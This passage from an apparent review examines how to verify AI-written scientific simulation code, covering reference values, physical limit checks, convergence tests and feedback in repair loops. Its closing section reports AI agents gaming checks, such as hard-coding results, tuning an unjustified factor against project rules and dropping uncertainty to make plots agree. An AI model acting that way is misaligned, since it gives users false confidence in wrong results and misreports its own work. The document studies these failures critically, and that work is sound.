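Trusted references can contain mistakes, such as the misprinted conversion factors in a radiation table and the reversed signs in the MOOSE reference files. A reference can also be correct but give a slightly different quantity from the one it is compared with. When Ji and Boriskina checked agent-written PHITS files against data from outside their benchmark, one file simulated a proton beam in water. The protons deposited the most energy at a depth of 15.65 cm, while the NIST tables gave a range of 15.77 cm. These numbers should differ, because the range describes where a proton stops and the energy peak lies slightly before that point. A test with a tolerance of 0.5 percent would have rejected this correct simulation.

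A computed reference can use different settings from the code being tested. Xia and colleagues compared their agent's energies for 40 crystal structures with calculations that used the standard settings of pymatgen, a widely used materials library. The median difference was under 6 meV per atom, but the mean was 62 meV, so a few crystals differed by far more. They found that in several cases with large deviations, from this task and a related one, the agent had chosen special settings for the material, such as an extra correction for the electrons in titanium oxides. Such a correction shifts the total energy, so the agent's value is no longer comparable with the reference.

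Xia and colleagues consider the agent's settings more appropriate than the standard ones. They are judging their own system, but they are right to call pymatgen's choices a reference and not the truth. A loop that treated every such difference as a bug would push the agent back toward the less suitable settings. Before anyone changes the code, the checker should confirm that both calculations use the same quantity, units, temperature and approximation. If independent programs agree with one another but not with the reference, the checker should also re-examine the reference.

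### Answers the model may already know

Silicon's lattice constant appears in many textbooks, so a language model has probably seen it in training. The model might write the expected value directly into the code or, less obviously, choose settings that push the result toward that value. Comparing the result with a measured reference would then reward the model for moving away from the correct PBE result.

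DREAMS records the calculations behind each reported value, which shows that the agents computed it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the record can't show whether remembered knowledge influenced the agents' choices. Some use of memory is harmless. For lithium, the agents started from a guess of about 3.49 Å and ended at 3.44 Å after the fit. A sound fit should give nearly the same answer from a different starting point, so repeating it with a deliberately poor guess is a quick test.

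The predator-prey model has been public since 2015, with versions in NetLogo, Java and C. Fachada and colleagues know of no public Python version, so the language models probably couldn't copy one, but they may have translated code in their training data. The language models' success rates could therefore be higher than for an unfamiliar model with an equally good specification.

A trusted solver can compute reference values that nobody has published, so the model cannot have memorized them. For example, a tester can change the thickness of a shield to an unusual value or arrange two materials in a new order.

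### From known cases to new ones

The main objection to reference checks is that most research problems have no known answer. The usual response is to test the program first on problems that do. This works best when the code, equations and approximations stay the same and the new inputs lie between those already tested. Outside those conditions, a program that passed the tests can still give wrong results on the new problem.

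A program that matches the reference on known cases may fail on a new case that depends on a part of the program the known cases barely tested. In the predator-prey study, 23 programs matched the reference under the first parameter set, and three of them failed under the second. Fachada and colleagues suggest that the second set's denser populations made small mistakes in the interactions more visible. The problem is worse when a test case sets a quantity to zero. The particles in PhysVEC's two-particle test did not interact, so a program with a wrong interaction term could still return the right energy.

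Numerical settings may not carry over either. For solid platinum, the DREAMS agents settled on an energy cutoff of 70 rydbergs (Ry), which limits how finely the calculation can describe the electrons. For carbon monoxide on a platinum surface, 80 Ry was not enough and they needed 95 Ry. A program that has passed its tests on the solid metal still needs a new convergence test on the surface.

The theory's error can also grow from one material to the next. In the table of diamond-type crystals, the expert's PBE error rises from 1.1 percent in silicon to 2.8 percent in tin. *Lattice dynamics and structural phase stability of group-IV elemental solids* links strong overestimates to PBE wrongly predicting a metal. Subtracting the error measured on silicon from the result for tin would remove less than half of tin's error.

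AI-written code adds a further difficulty, because a model may write a new program or input file for the new case. A pass on the old file is then evidence of the model's general ability, not of the new file's correctness. Codex CLI solved most of PHITSBench's write-from-scratch tasks, and three of the four simulations that Ji and Boriskina checked outside the benchmark agreed with the reference data. The fourth, the lead attenuation, came out 14 percent too low. Without a reference value for that case, the benchmark score would not have shown that this was the file to distrust. The earlier pass is stronger evidence when the tested program stays fixed and only a short list of inputs changes.

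## Checking results against physical limits

Limit checks don't need a trusted reference value, so they also work on problems with no known answer. Some let far more wrong programs pass than others. The checks use, roughly from weakest to strongest, units, bounds, conservation laws, symmetries, limiting cases, the order of convergence and manufactured solutions.

### Units, bounds and conservation laws

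Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Chain of Unit-Physics*, asked several language models to write a program that computes the ignition delay of hydrogen, the time the hot fuel mixture takes to ignite, starting at 1300 K and atmospheric pressure. The program could look up gas properties in Cantera, a chemistry library, but had to do the time-stepping itself. Sharma and Raman intended the gas to burn in a closed vessel of fixed volume, but they did not specify this in the prompt.

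A *units check* would catch the missing density in the lead example, but it would miss an error by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote a function for a fixed volume using the energy equation for constant pressure. That equation has enthalpy where internal energy belongs, but both are in joules per kilogram, and the heat capacities in the two equations also share a unit.

A *bound* is a limit on a single value. Sonnet's program drove the temperature to about −56,199 K, which any test for a positive temperature would reject. Cantera raised an error in this case, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's program would have hidden it. That program caught Cantera's errors and set all rates of change to zero, so the run could continue with meaningless numbers. A bound does not catch wrong values that are plausible, such as the 88 percent transmission in the lead example.

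A *conservation law* is a stricter check because it links several values. In a closed, insulated vessel of fixed volume, burning turns chemical energy into heat, but the total internal energy stays the same. The constant-pressure equation breaks this balance even when every temperature looks reasonable. However, the balance holds at any reaction speed, so a program that made every reaction twice as fast would still conserve mass and energy, even though its ignition delay would be half the correct value.

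Some errors pass all three checks. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B defined ignition as the moment the gas had warmed by 100 K. Sharma and Raman count this definition as wrong, but every temperature and pressure in such a run could be correct.

### Tests written before the code

In Sharma and Raman's system, a human expert writes the physical checks before the models write code to satisfy them. One model plans the work and another writes four candidate programs in parallel. Other agents run the candidates, apply the checks and report failures to the planner.

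For this kind of reactor, the example checks require that:

- the mass fractions of the chemicals lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1
- the temperature stays within a set range, and the pressure and density are positive
- the pressure agrees with the ideal gas law
- the amount of nitrogen does not change
- the energies and reaction rates have the right units

The list has no energy balance, though Sharma and Raman give one for detonations. A program that uses the constant-pressure equation could therefore satisfy every item. The tolerance of 10⁻¹⁶ on the sum of the mass fractions is also too tight. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the only number that close to 1 is 1 itself, so ordinary rounding could make a correct program fail.

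The system produced a working program in five or six iterations. In five repeats of the task, it succeeded four times and ran out of budget once. Between 1300 and 2400 K, the program's results differed from those of a human expert's program by 0.0031 percent on average. Both programs used the same integration method and time step, so the close match shows that they solve the same equations in nearly the same way, but not that the ignition delays agree with experiments.

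The other models Sharma and Raman tried, including the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, failed the task, but they did not have the expert's checks. Sharma and Raman also did not test a version of their own system that could run and revise its code without those checks. Their results on this one combustion problem therefore don't show how much the physical tests contributed.

### Symmetries and limiting cases

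If the equations, geometry and conditions of a problem are all symmetric, the solution usually is too. Suppose a uniform rod starts warm in the middle while both ends stay at 0 °C. The temperature profile must look the same from either end. A loop that skips the first grid cell breaks this symmetry, so a *symmetry check* catches it. The check misses a conductivity set to half the correct value, because that error slows the cooling equally on both sides.

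A symmetric problem can also have an asymmetric answer. When the load on a straight column exceeds a critical value, the straight shape still satisfies the equations but is unstable, and a real column bends to one side. A symmetry check would accept the straight column and reject the bent one. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* reports a buckling problem of this kind in which the wrong answer passed every automated check.

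A *limiting case* sets a parameter to an extreme value where theory gives the answer. In the lead example, the transmitted share must approach 1 as the plate becomes very thin and 0 as it becomes very thick. The program without the minus sign fails for a thick plate, but the program without the density passes both tests. Switching off the reaction in the graphene furnace was a more useful test of this kind because it exposed the faulty transport term, though it could not reveal a mistake in the reaction itself.

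### Order of convergence

As the grid becomes finer, a solver's discretization error should shrink at a predictable rate. For a method of order p, the error is roughly

e = C × hᵖ

where h is the grid spacing and C depends on the problem. Halving the spacing divides the error by 2ᵖ, so a tester can work out the observed order from two runs:

p = log₂(error on the coarse grid / error on the fine grid)

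If the error falls from 0.040 to 0.010, the ratio is 4 and the observed order is 2. If it falls only to 0.020, the ratio is 2 and the observed order is 1. In a method that should be second-order, an observed order of 1 reveals a fault, such as a less accurate formula at the boundary than in the interior.

A reference check might miss that fault, because if the correct value is 1, an error of 0.020 is well within a 5 percent tolerance. The fault matters when the user needs more accuracy. To reduce the error from 0.040 to 0.001, the correct method needs a grid about 6 times finer, while the faulty one needs a grid 40 times finer.

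This calculation requires the exact solution. Without it, a tester can compare results from three grids. If the correct answer is 1, a program might return 1.040, 1.010 and 1.0025 as the spacing halves twice. The results change by 0.030 and then 0.0075, so the ratio is again 4 and the order is 2. But a program with the wrong conductivity might return 1.240, 1.210 and 1.2025. The changes are the same, so this program also appears second-order, even though its results converge to 1.2 instead of 1.

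A correct program can fail the test too. The expected order appears only when the solution is smooth and the grid is fine enough to resolve it, so a second-order method may show a lower order near a shock. In a time-dependent problem, the time step adds its own error. If the time-stepping is first-order and the tester halves both the spacing and the time step, the whole program can look first-order. Dividing the time step by 4 each time the spacing halves avoids this.

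### Manufactured solutions

A tester who needs an exact solution can choose one and then construct a problem that it solves. This is the method of *manufactured solutions*. Take the heat equation with a source term:

u_t = u_xx + s

Here u is the temperature and s is the heat added at each point. The subscripts stand for one derivative with respect to time t and two with respect to position x. For a rod that runs from x = 0 to x = 1, choose

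u = sin(πx)e^(−t)

This need not describe any real rod. Its derivatives are

u_t = −sin(πx)e^(−t)

u_xx = −π² sin(πx)e^(−t)

Rearranging the heat equation then gives the source that makes the chosen u an exact solution:

s = u_t − u_xx = (π² − 1) sin(πx)e^(−t)

The tester runs the solver with this source, a starting temperature of sin(πx), and both ends at zero. At time 1, the exact temperature in the middle of the rod is e^(−1), or about 0.368. The difference between the program's value and the exact value should shrink at the expected rate as the grid becomes finer.

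Suppose the program has a stray factor of one half in front of u_xx. Solving the altered equation by hand shows that the temperature in the middle approaches 0.820 on finer grids. The error levels off at about 0.45, which exposes the mistake. The three-grid comparison would not have revealed it because the results still converge at the normal rate.

The test can't show whether the heat equation was the right choice, because the tester derives the source from that same equation. A real rod might also lose heat through its sides, which would add a term −ku, where k is a constant. If the specification omits this term, the tester will derive s without it. The solver can then reproduce the chosen u at the expected order and still overestimate the real rod's temperature.

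The choice of u also determines which errors the test can find. Here u is zero at both ends, so a program that sets the ends to zero regardless of what the user requests would pass. A solution with different, changing values at the two ends would expose this error.

Computer algebra software can derive the source term, so much of the test is easy to automate. But the solver must accept arbitrary source terms, and someone still has to state the intended equation correctly.

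### When a limit does not apply

Every physical limit holds only under certain conditions, and a check that ignores them can reject correct code. The total energy of an isolated group of atoms is constant, so a steady energy drift in a molecular dynamics simulation often means the time step is too long. A thermostat adds and removes energy, so the atoms are no longer isolated and their total energy can change even when the code is correct.

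The atoms in a simple crystal vibrate like weights on springs. At a fixed temperature, the vibrational energy of N such atoms typically deviates from its average by a fraction of 1/√(3N), or about 1.8 percent for 1,000 atoms. A check that allows a change of only 0.1 percent would reject a correct simulation. To pass the check, a model revising its code in a loop might then remove the thermostat that holds the temperature fixed, and the simulation would no longer match the request.

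A better test depends on the thermostat. The Nosé–Hoover method, for example, conserves a quantity that includes the energy exchanged with the thermostat, so a checker can monitor that quantity instead of the atoms' energy. The atoms' energy is still useful to check, because if it stays perfectly constant, the thermostat is probably not working.

Sharma and Raman's nitrogen test has a similar condition. Nitrogen passes through many flames almost unchanged, but at high temperatures some of it reacts with oxygen to form nitrogen oxides. A correct program that includes those reactions would fail the test. Whoever writes a limit check should therefore record its conditions so that the controlling program can compare them with the specification before applying the check.

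### Testing finished runs in AutoMOOSE

*AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes a system that turns a request into a MOOSE simulation of how a material's internal structure changes. An agent called the Skeptic then tests each finished run against physical laws chosen for that type of problem.

Their main example is the growth of grains, the small crystals that make up a piece of metal. In hot copper, larger grains grow at the expense of smaller ones. The Skeptic checks that the run reaches its end time, starts with the requested number of grains and shows no sustained increase in that number. It also tests a growth law:

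1/N(t) − 1/N₀ = kt

Here N₀ is the initial number of grains, N(t) is the number at time t, and k is the growth rate. A graph of 1/N against time should be a straight line with a positive slope. The Skeptic requires an R² of at least 0.90, where 1 means the line fits the data perfectly.

This law describes the average behavior of many grains and can fit poorly when there are only a few. Manna and colleagues simulated 15 grains at four temperatures and compared the results with those from human-written input files.

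| Temperature | AutoMOOSE: grains left, R² | Human-written: grains left, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 15, no growth | 15, no growth |
| 450 K | 13, 0.749 | 13, 0.750 |
| 600 K | 6, 0.898 | 7, 0.804 |
| 750 K | 3, 0.951 | 4, 0.922 |

Only the runs at 750 K meet the criterion. The human-written runs also fail at the other temperatures, so these failures are not evidence that the AI made a mistake. At 300 K the grain boundaries barely move, so no growth is the correct result, but the test requires a positive slope.

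AutoMOOSE wrote a valid input for all 25 tasks in a grain-growth benchmark. Nineteen runs finished and showed growth, and 15 of those passed every test. The other four fell slightly short of the required R² and may well have been correct. The Skeptic selected the same 15 runs as the benchmark's criteria, but the two sets of criteria overlap heavily and share the 0.90 threshold, so they were almost bound to agree. Manna and colleagues nevertheless present the Skeptic's verdicts as independent support for the benchmark's criteria.

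A run can also pass the growth test with the wrong physics. Four benchmark runs used placeholder constants that made the grain boundaries far too mobile. According to the results table, three of them still satisfied the growth law, because the law holds at any growth rate. The system rejected them because they did not finish. Elsewhere, Manna and colleagues say these runs diverged at the first step, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

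The Skeptic's test across several temperatures has a similar weakness. The growth rate k should follow the Arrhenius law, so a graph of ln k against 1/T should be a straight line whose slope gives the activation energy, the energy barrier to boundary movement. For the 15-grain runs, the line had an R² of 0.994 but gave an activation energy of 0.296 eV, 29 percent above the 0.23 eV in the input. The human-written code gave 0.267 eV. Checking only that the line is straight would miss this discrepancy, which appears when the energy is compared with the input. Manna and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations and found that the discrepancy came from the small number of grains. Runs with 100 or 200 grains gave between 0.232 and 0.236 eV.

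They also simulated an iron-chromium alloy that separates into two phases. Total chromium must stay constant, the free energy must fall, and the compositions must approach known equilibrium values. The amount of chromium changed by 6.3 parts per million, within the limit of 10, and the run passed the other two tests. But it could also have passed if the atoms had moved ten times too fast, because their mobility affects how quickly the alloy separates but doesn't change any of these requirements.

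Manna and colleagues' later paper on the software, also titled *AutoMOOSE*, describes the tests as rejection criteria and "not a proof of physical correctness". The published code lets the grain count rise by one between outputs and end above its minimum by up to 10 percent of its maximum. A run that starts with 500 grains could therefore regain 50 and still pass.

The Skeptic only accepts or rejects results. A separate module can change the time step, mesh or run length, and the Skeptic then tests the new run. The module cannot change the material's physical properties, which keeps the system from altering the physics just to pass a test.

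### Judging rendered frames

A numerical limit check requires someone to turn a physical expectation into a formula. In Shende and Camburn's system, a model instead writes the criteria for each simulation in words, and the vision model applies them to the eight frames. This method suits faults that are easy to see but awkward to define. Shende and Camburn found two such faults in programs that a model had written in a single attempt: a flow past an obstacle that never developed a wake, and a checkerboard pattern in an electromagnetic field.

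A visual check can't detect small numerical errors, such as a chromium loss of 10 parts per million or a swing that is half a percent too wide. A check that uses eight frames can also miss what happens between them. In one convection simulation, the frames changed so gradually that the vision model first judged the animation to be static.

The written criteria can also be wrong. Shende and Camburn simulated the Gray–Scott model, in which chemicals react and spread to form patterns. This system dissipates energy, but the validator checked that energy was conserved, so it gave a correct simulation a failing score.

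Across seven scenarios, the average score for physics accuracy was 91 percent, and six scenarios reached the 85 percent target. The vision model that guided the repairs also assigned these scores, so they do not show how often the physics was correct.

### The Judge Agent's figures

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* makes much larger claims for automated checking. Its sole author, Chengshuai Yang, founded the company that develops the system, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest.

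Before a run, the Judge uses five fixed rules to check the specification and the planned method. The rules cover the units, the boundary and initial conditions, whether the problem has a unique and stable solution, the type of problem, and the computation required. After the run, the Judge audits the result for properties such as conservation, symmetry and physical bounds. If the Judge rejects a plan, the system can redesign it up to three times.

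For the Judge Agent paper, twelve outside scientists each submitted six problems they had already solved, and a coordinator with no ties to the company collected them. The success rate was 53 percent (38 of 72 problems) without the Judge and 89 percent (64 of 72) with it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 80 to 95 percent for the rate with the Judge. On the 24 hardest problems, the number solved rose from 7 to 19.

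This is the paper's best evidence, but some of the gain may come from the extra attempts that follow a rejection. Yang did not register the study publicly in advance, and the paper does not name the scientists. It also gives the underlying model as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one place and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another.

The main claim is that the Judge cut silent failures from 42 to 1.5 percent. Those figures cover the outside problems and two other sets combined.

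| Set | Cases | Failures without the Judge | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development problems | 12 | 5 | Used to design the Judge's checks |
| Outside problems | 72 | 34 | Submitted by the 12 scientists |
| Adversarial inputs | 50 | 17 (by subtraction) | Designed to probe the system's limits |
| All | 134 | 56 (42%) | |

The paper does not list results without the Judge for the adversarial inputs, so the figure of 17 was calculated by subtracting the other failures from the reported total of 56. These inputs were deliberately difficult, so they can't show how often failures occur in ordinary use. A good result on the development problems is unsurprising. Some of the 56 failures may not have been silent. Two of the outside problems ran out of memory even with the Judge, and a program that does so does not return a plausible answer.

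The 1.5 percent is 2 of the 134 cases. However, the paper's list of adversarial inputs shows three errors that the audit missed, which would make the rate 2.2 percent. One outside problem also ended in a wrong answer. If the system gave no warning about it, the rate would be 3 percent.

Most of the improvement came from checks before the run. According to the paper, the five rules caught 48 of the 56 failures, and the audit caught another six. On the outside problems, removing only the rule about unique and stable solutions reduced the number solved from 64 to 50. Removing only the audit left the number at 64, but six more results with unphysical features went unnoticed.

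## What to tell the model when a check fails

When a check fails, the controlling program has to report the failure to the model. The message can be just the word "wrong", or it can include the error log, the computed value, the expected value, the physical law that the result violated, or the line that probably contains the mistake. More detail should make the fault easier to find, but including the expected value also gives the model the number it has to produce to pass.

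### What each message adds

In the second turn of the lead example, the model left out the density, and the program printed 0.883 instead of 0.243. The table shows what a model could infer from each kind of message.

| Message | In the lead example | What the model can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Wrong" | There is a mistake somewhere |
| Error log | Empty, because the program ran | Nothing more |
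| Computed value | 0.883 | Too many photons get through, if the model knows roughly how lead behaves |
| Expected value | 0.243 | The exponent is about 11.4 times too small |
| Violated rule | The exponent has units of cm³/g | A density is missing |
| Suspected line | The line with the exponential | Where to look, but not what to change |

The expected value is a strong clue here because lead has a density of 11.35 g/cm³. A violated rule can point to the mistake even more directly, but only if some rule covers it. The limit check on the transmitted share does not flag 0.883. The rule must also be right for the problem. Song and Liu found that a report based on a misread specification can make the code worse.

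*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) measures feedback in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely explanations. Picking the right edit out of 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits. Trying one candidate and learning only whether it passed yields about 0.011 bits on average. The returned value contains at least as much information as the pass/fail result, and an execution trace, which records every variable during the run, contains at least as much as the returned value. These comparisons assume a perfect reader, and a model may extract much less from a long trace.

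Adnan and Kuhn tested traces on programming tasks that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve after five repairs. They gave each model six more attempts per task, either as a new repair loop with traces or as fresh attempts with no feedback. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks call many software libraries, the models fixed 299 of 1,014 failures with traces and 227 with fresh attempts. (The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 26.7 percent for traces, but the counts for the four models work out to 29.5 percent.) When the models saw traces from every failing test instead of just one, they fixed only 261.

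On competition problems, models repaired 22 of 449 failures when given a trace and 29 when they made a fresh attempt. The difference could be due to chance. Adnan and Kuhn suspect that models fail these problems mostly by misunderstanding them, though they did not classify the failures to confirm this. The trace of a program built on the wrong idea still looks orderly.

Error logs are more useful when code crashes, though they often lack the information needed for a fix. *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge* (2026) starts from 113 failed programs for ROOT, a data-analysis package used in particle physics. With up to five repairs, DeepSeek V4 Pro fixed 59.3 percent of them from the raw output and 77.9 percent when the system could also look up relevant parts of ROOT. A program counted as fixed if it ran and its log showed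 no problem. When another model compared 85 of the final programs with reference programs, the pass rates were lower, at 51.8 and 65.9 percent.

Results on general code show a smaller advantage for detailed messages. *FeedbackEval* (2025) reports a repair rate of 57.9 percent with test output and 62.9 percent with advice from a simulated expert who had seen the solution. A replication, *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), found test output best overall, but telling the model only that its code had failed was competitive and did slightly better on one of the two task sets.

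### Ten turns on five quantum problems

*Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model repairing scientific code benefits from seeing the expected value. The paper's system, Q-SAGE, has a model write a program to solve a physics or optimization problem with a quantum-computing method, then checks the program's answer against that of a trusted conventional solver.

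The experiment covered five families of problems, with four instances each. Five models attempted every instance ten times with each of two kinds of feedback, for a total of 400 runs per family. Each run could last up to ten turns. One kind of feedback gave the model only the output of its last program, either an error message or a wrong number. The other also gave it the expected number. The table gives the share of runs that had succeeded by each turn, averaged over all models and both kinds of feedback.

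| Problem | What the program computes | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising model | Lowest energy of interacting spins in a magnetic field | 29.5% | 78.5% | 88% |
| MaxCut | Split of a network that cuts the most links | 25.3% | 80.3% | 90.5% |
| Hydrogen molecule | Lowest energy at a given bond length | 12.8% | 26.3% | 29% |
| Schwinger model | Change over time in a simplified system of particles and fields | 0.5% | 5.5% | 9% |
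| Fermi–Hubbard model | Lowest energy of electrons hopping between sites in a solid | 0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

Most of the improvement came within five turns. The two easiest families need a fairly direct translation into quantum form, while the others need more complicated transformations. For the Schwinger and Fermi–Hubbard models, no language model improved significantly over its first turn. The newest language model in the study dates from February 2026, so current ones may do better.

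Showing the model the expected value made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't help, because the statistical test was probably insensitive. Baresi and colleagues' p-values for the comparison between turns match a test on four numbers per group, one for each problem instance. If they compared the two kinds of feedback in the same way, even complete separation between the groups would give a p-value no lower than about 0.03, and the test would miss a moderate benefit.

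Weaker models often produced code that did not run. On the Schwinger model, 93 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures were code generation errors, mostly because it mixed explanations with the code. GPT-5.2, the strongest model, usually got past code generation. Wrong numbers, which are silent errors, made up 71 percent of its failures on the Schwinger model and 91 percent on the hydrogen molecule.

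A model can have a higher share of numerical errors and still make fewer of them. GPT-5.2 produced only about 39 wrong numbers on the hydrogen molecule, compared with about 620 from a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 had few failures overall, and nearly all of them were numerical. But on the Schwinger model, GPT-5.2 produced more wrong numbers than any other language model, because more of its programs ran far enough to return a number.

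First turns were short, but the time to a correct answer varied widely, and some runs took orders of magnitude longer than a single turn. The increase was significant in all five families, but when models were analyzed separately, it was not significant for GPT-5.2 or the larger Qwen model. These times exclude runs that used all ten turns and failed. For the Fermi–Hubbard model, each program could run for up to 50 minutes, so ten turns could take more than eight hours. Timeouts caused about three quarters of GPT-5.2's failures on that problem.

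### Whether the loop can do without a reference

The experiment by Baresi and colleagues doesn't support their inference that developers who have no reference value may still get correct solutions in a few turns "without relying on an oracle". With both kinds of feedback, the reference solver determined whether the run continued. A model that was given only its own wrong number still got another turn because the number was wrong, and the run ended as soon as its answer matched the reference.

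Without a reference, a developer might have ten programs that return ten different energies and no indication of which to keep. The 88 percent success rate for the Ising model is the chance that at least one of the ten programs is right, not that a developer would pick the right one.

The experiment could test the inference by letting the model decide when to stop and using the reference only afterward to score its choice. Evidence from ordinary software suggests that models would often stop too soon. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), a study of coding agents, 81 percent of the failed repairs examined for Claude Code and 100 percent of those for Codex had passed the agent's own tests at least once. A limit check or a known special case could provide a better stopping rule, but either would put an oracle back in the loop.

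### Feedback or just another try

A model that gets five turns also gets five chances, so some of the improvement in Q-SAGE would have occurred without any feedback. Baresi and colleagues do not estimate how much, but their figures allow a rough calculation. If every independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in five tries is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

For the Ising model, p is 0.295 and the result is 82.6 percent. The table compares this calculation with the observed rates.

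| Problem | Five independent tries, at most | Observed by turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ising model | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| MaxCut | 76.7% | 80.3% |
| Hydrogen molecule | 49.6% | 26.3% |
| Schwinger model | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Fermi–Hubbard model | 0% | 0.5% |

The calculated values are upper bounds because they treat all models and instances as equally likely to succeed. Suppose half the models solved a problem 59 percent of the time and the other half never did. The average would still be 29.5 percent, but after five tries nearly all of the first half and none of the second would have succeeded, for a total of 49 percent instead of 82.6. Models did differ in this way on the hydrogen molecule, where GPT-5.2 failed only 43 times over its 80 runs, while DeepSeek-V3.2 failed in nearly every turn.

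The observed rate for the Ising model is therefore compatible with a large benefit from feedback or with none. The MaxCut rate exceeds its bound, which suggests that the loop did better than blind retrying. But the bound depends on the measured first-turn success rate, and if the true rate were 28 percent instead of 25.3, the bound would be above the observed value. For the two hardest problems, first-turn successes are too rare for a useful estimate.

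The experiment needs a control that gives the same models up to ten fresh attempts from the original prompt and still uses the reference to determine when to stop. A second control could return the failed program with only the word "wrong", to separate the effect of the message from the effect of seeing the old code.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) ran both controls on 378 short programming tasks, using small models with up to eight retries. The table shows the share of tasks solved by three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

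| Retry condition | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and "wrong" | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |

Giving the model the test output was not significantly better than only telling it that the check had failed, even though the output included the failing input, the expected value and the observed value. The smallest model appeared to gain 12.2 points from the test output when the baseline was no retries, but it scored 6.1 points lower than it did with fresh attempts.

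Verma attributes the loss to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the earlier program. Models that saw their failed code returned a nearly identical program in 33 to 68 percent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 percent of fresh attempts. The loss was smaller for models with better first attempts, so it may not apply to the much larger models in Q-SAGE.

Other comparisons suggest that feedback becomes more valuable as models improve. The largest model that Adnan and Kuhn tested repaired 58 of 214 failures on BigCodeBench when given traces, and 34 with fresh attempts. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program again without feedback. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), repair did at least as well as fresh attempts for three of four models, although the two methods also used different levels of randomness.

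### When every attempt makes the same mistake

Retrying can't help if every attempt rests on the same misunderstanding. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, had four models make five separate attempts to fix each of 50 bugs in Python software, including the astronomy package Astropy and the mathematics package SymPy. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44 percent of its fixes passed the projects' tests. All five of its fixes failed on 19 of the bugs.

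In one Astropy task, the software wrongly converted a data array when a user added it to a table. The correct fix removes the conversion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the conversion and added a warning about it, and all its five attempts failed. GPT-5 made the same misinterpretation in all five attempts.

Mehta found that the wrong fixes for a bug resembled one another far more than they resembled fixes for other bugs. That comparison overstates the repetition, because any two fixes for the same bug are likely to touch the same code. But the success counts also show that the attempts were not independent, since for most bugs either all five succeeded or none did. If attempts had been independent and succeeded at GPT-5's average rate, three attempts per bug would have fixed about 83 percent of the bugs, but they fixed 58 percent.

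Asking GPT-5 to do more thinking before fixing a bug did not help much. It fixed 46.0 percent of the bugs when it first had to state its understanding of the bug, and 44.0 percent when it first had to write a failing test. None of these attempts used the projects' test results as feedback, so the experiment shows the limits of repeated attempts and prompting but does not test the limits of feedback.

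Numerical feedback can also leave a model stuck. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) describes supervising Claude Code on a cosmology program that predicts how strongly galaxies cluster at different scales. The agent could compare the program's output with that of an established code, CLASS-PT. For 33 of the project's 57 sessions, it adjusted coefficients while some errors remained between 8 and 86 percent. No set of coefficients could have worked, because the agent's design was based on the assumption that the motions of matter blur a pattern in the clustering equally in all directions. In the observed positions of galaxies, the blurring depends on the angle to the line of sight.

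When Nguyen told the agent that its design might be wrong, it reaffirmed the design. After Nguyen named the missing physics, the agent rebuilt the calculation in one session, and the errors fell to 1 or 2 percent. Reference values had shown that the output was wrong, but the agent needed a physical explanation to find out why. This is a single project, and Nguyen did not test whether pointing to the relevant part of CLASS-PT would have worked as well.

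Another way out is to explore several programs at once. *Execution-Grounded Agents* describes Oracle-Guided Trajectory Search, which has three steps:

1. The model writes several candidate programs.
2. An oracle runs them and reports crashes, deviations from expected numbers, and violations of physical rules.
3. The search continues from the candidate with the most informative report.

The search raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-70b, an older model, from 58 to 84 percent on 50 scientific coding tasks. The gain combines the effects of feedback, extra candidates and selection by the oracle. How much the candidates' scores differed was a better indicator of when the search would beat repeatedly repairing one program than the type of failure, which did not predict it. This fits the other evidence, because the oracle has little to choose between if every candidate contains the same mistake.

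### Passing the check without fixing the code

A model can also make a check pass without fixing the mistake. In the lead example, it could replace the calculation with `print(0.243)`. It could also keep the faulty formula and multiply the result by 0.275, which gives 0.243. If it had access to the checking script, it could widen the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.65, so that 0.883 would pass. Similar cases of all three appear in recent work.

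After the redesign in Nguyen's project, two of the program's nine output curves still failed. The agent added an adjustable factor, α, to one formula, searched for the best value between 0 and 1, and settled on 0.27. All nine curves then matched the reference to within 1 percent, and the agent saved the change as a fix. The project's written rules prohibited "fudge factors", but the agent treated α as an ordinary parameter in an existing formula.

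Nguyen asked whether α came from the theory or the reference code, and the agent confirmed that it came from neither. Setting α to zero also pushed errors above 1 percent in curves that should not have needed a correction. The real fault was an older formula that still ignored direction. Correcting it took three lines of code, and all nine curves then passed without α.

In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz reports similar behavior from Claude Opus 4.5 during a calculation in particle theory. The model adjusted parameters to make plots agree instead of finding the errors. It also left out part of the uncertainty because it judged the variations too large, then smoothed the curve. Schwartz found further mistakes by requiring standard cross-checks, such as agreement with simpler calculations in known limits. The model carried out each check in about five minutes but had not identified which ones to perform.

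**Hard-coding a result.** Qiu and colleagues found plotting scripts that drew curves from typed-in constants. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) describes an audit of agents that reproduced social-science results. A language model checked the runs for reported numbers that the program had not computed from the data, and rated 293 runs clean and 42 not clean. The unclean runs received lower grades on average, so hard-coding brought no visible advantage in this case.

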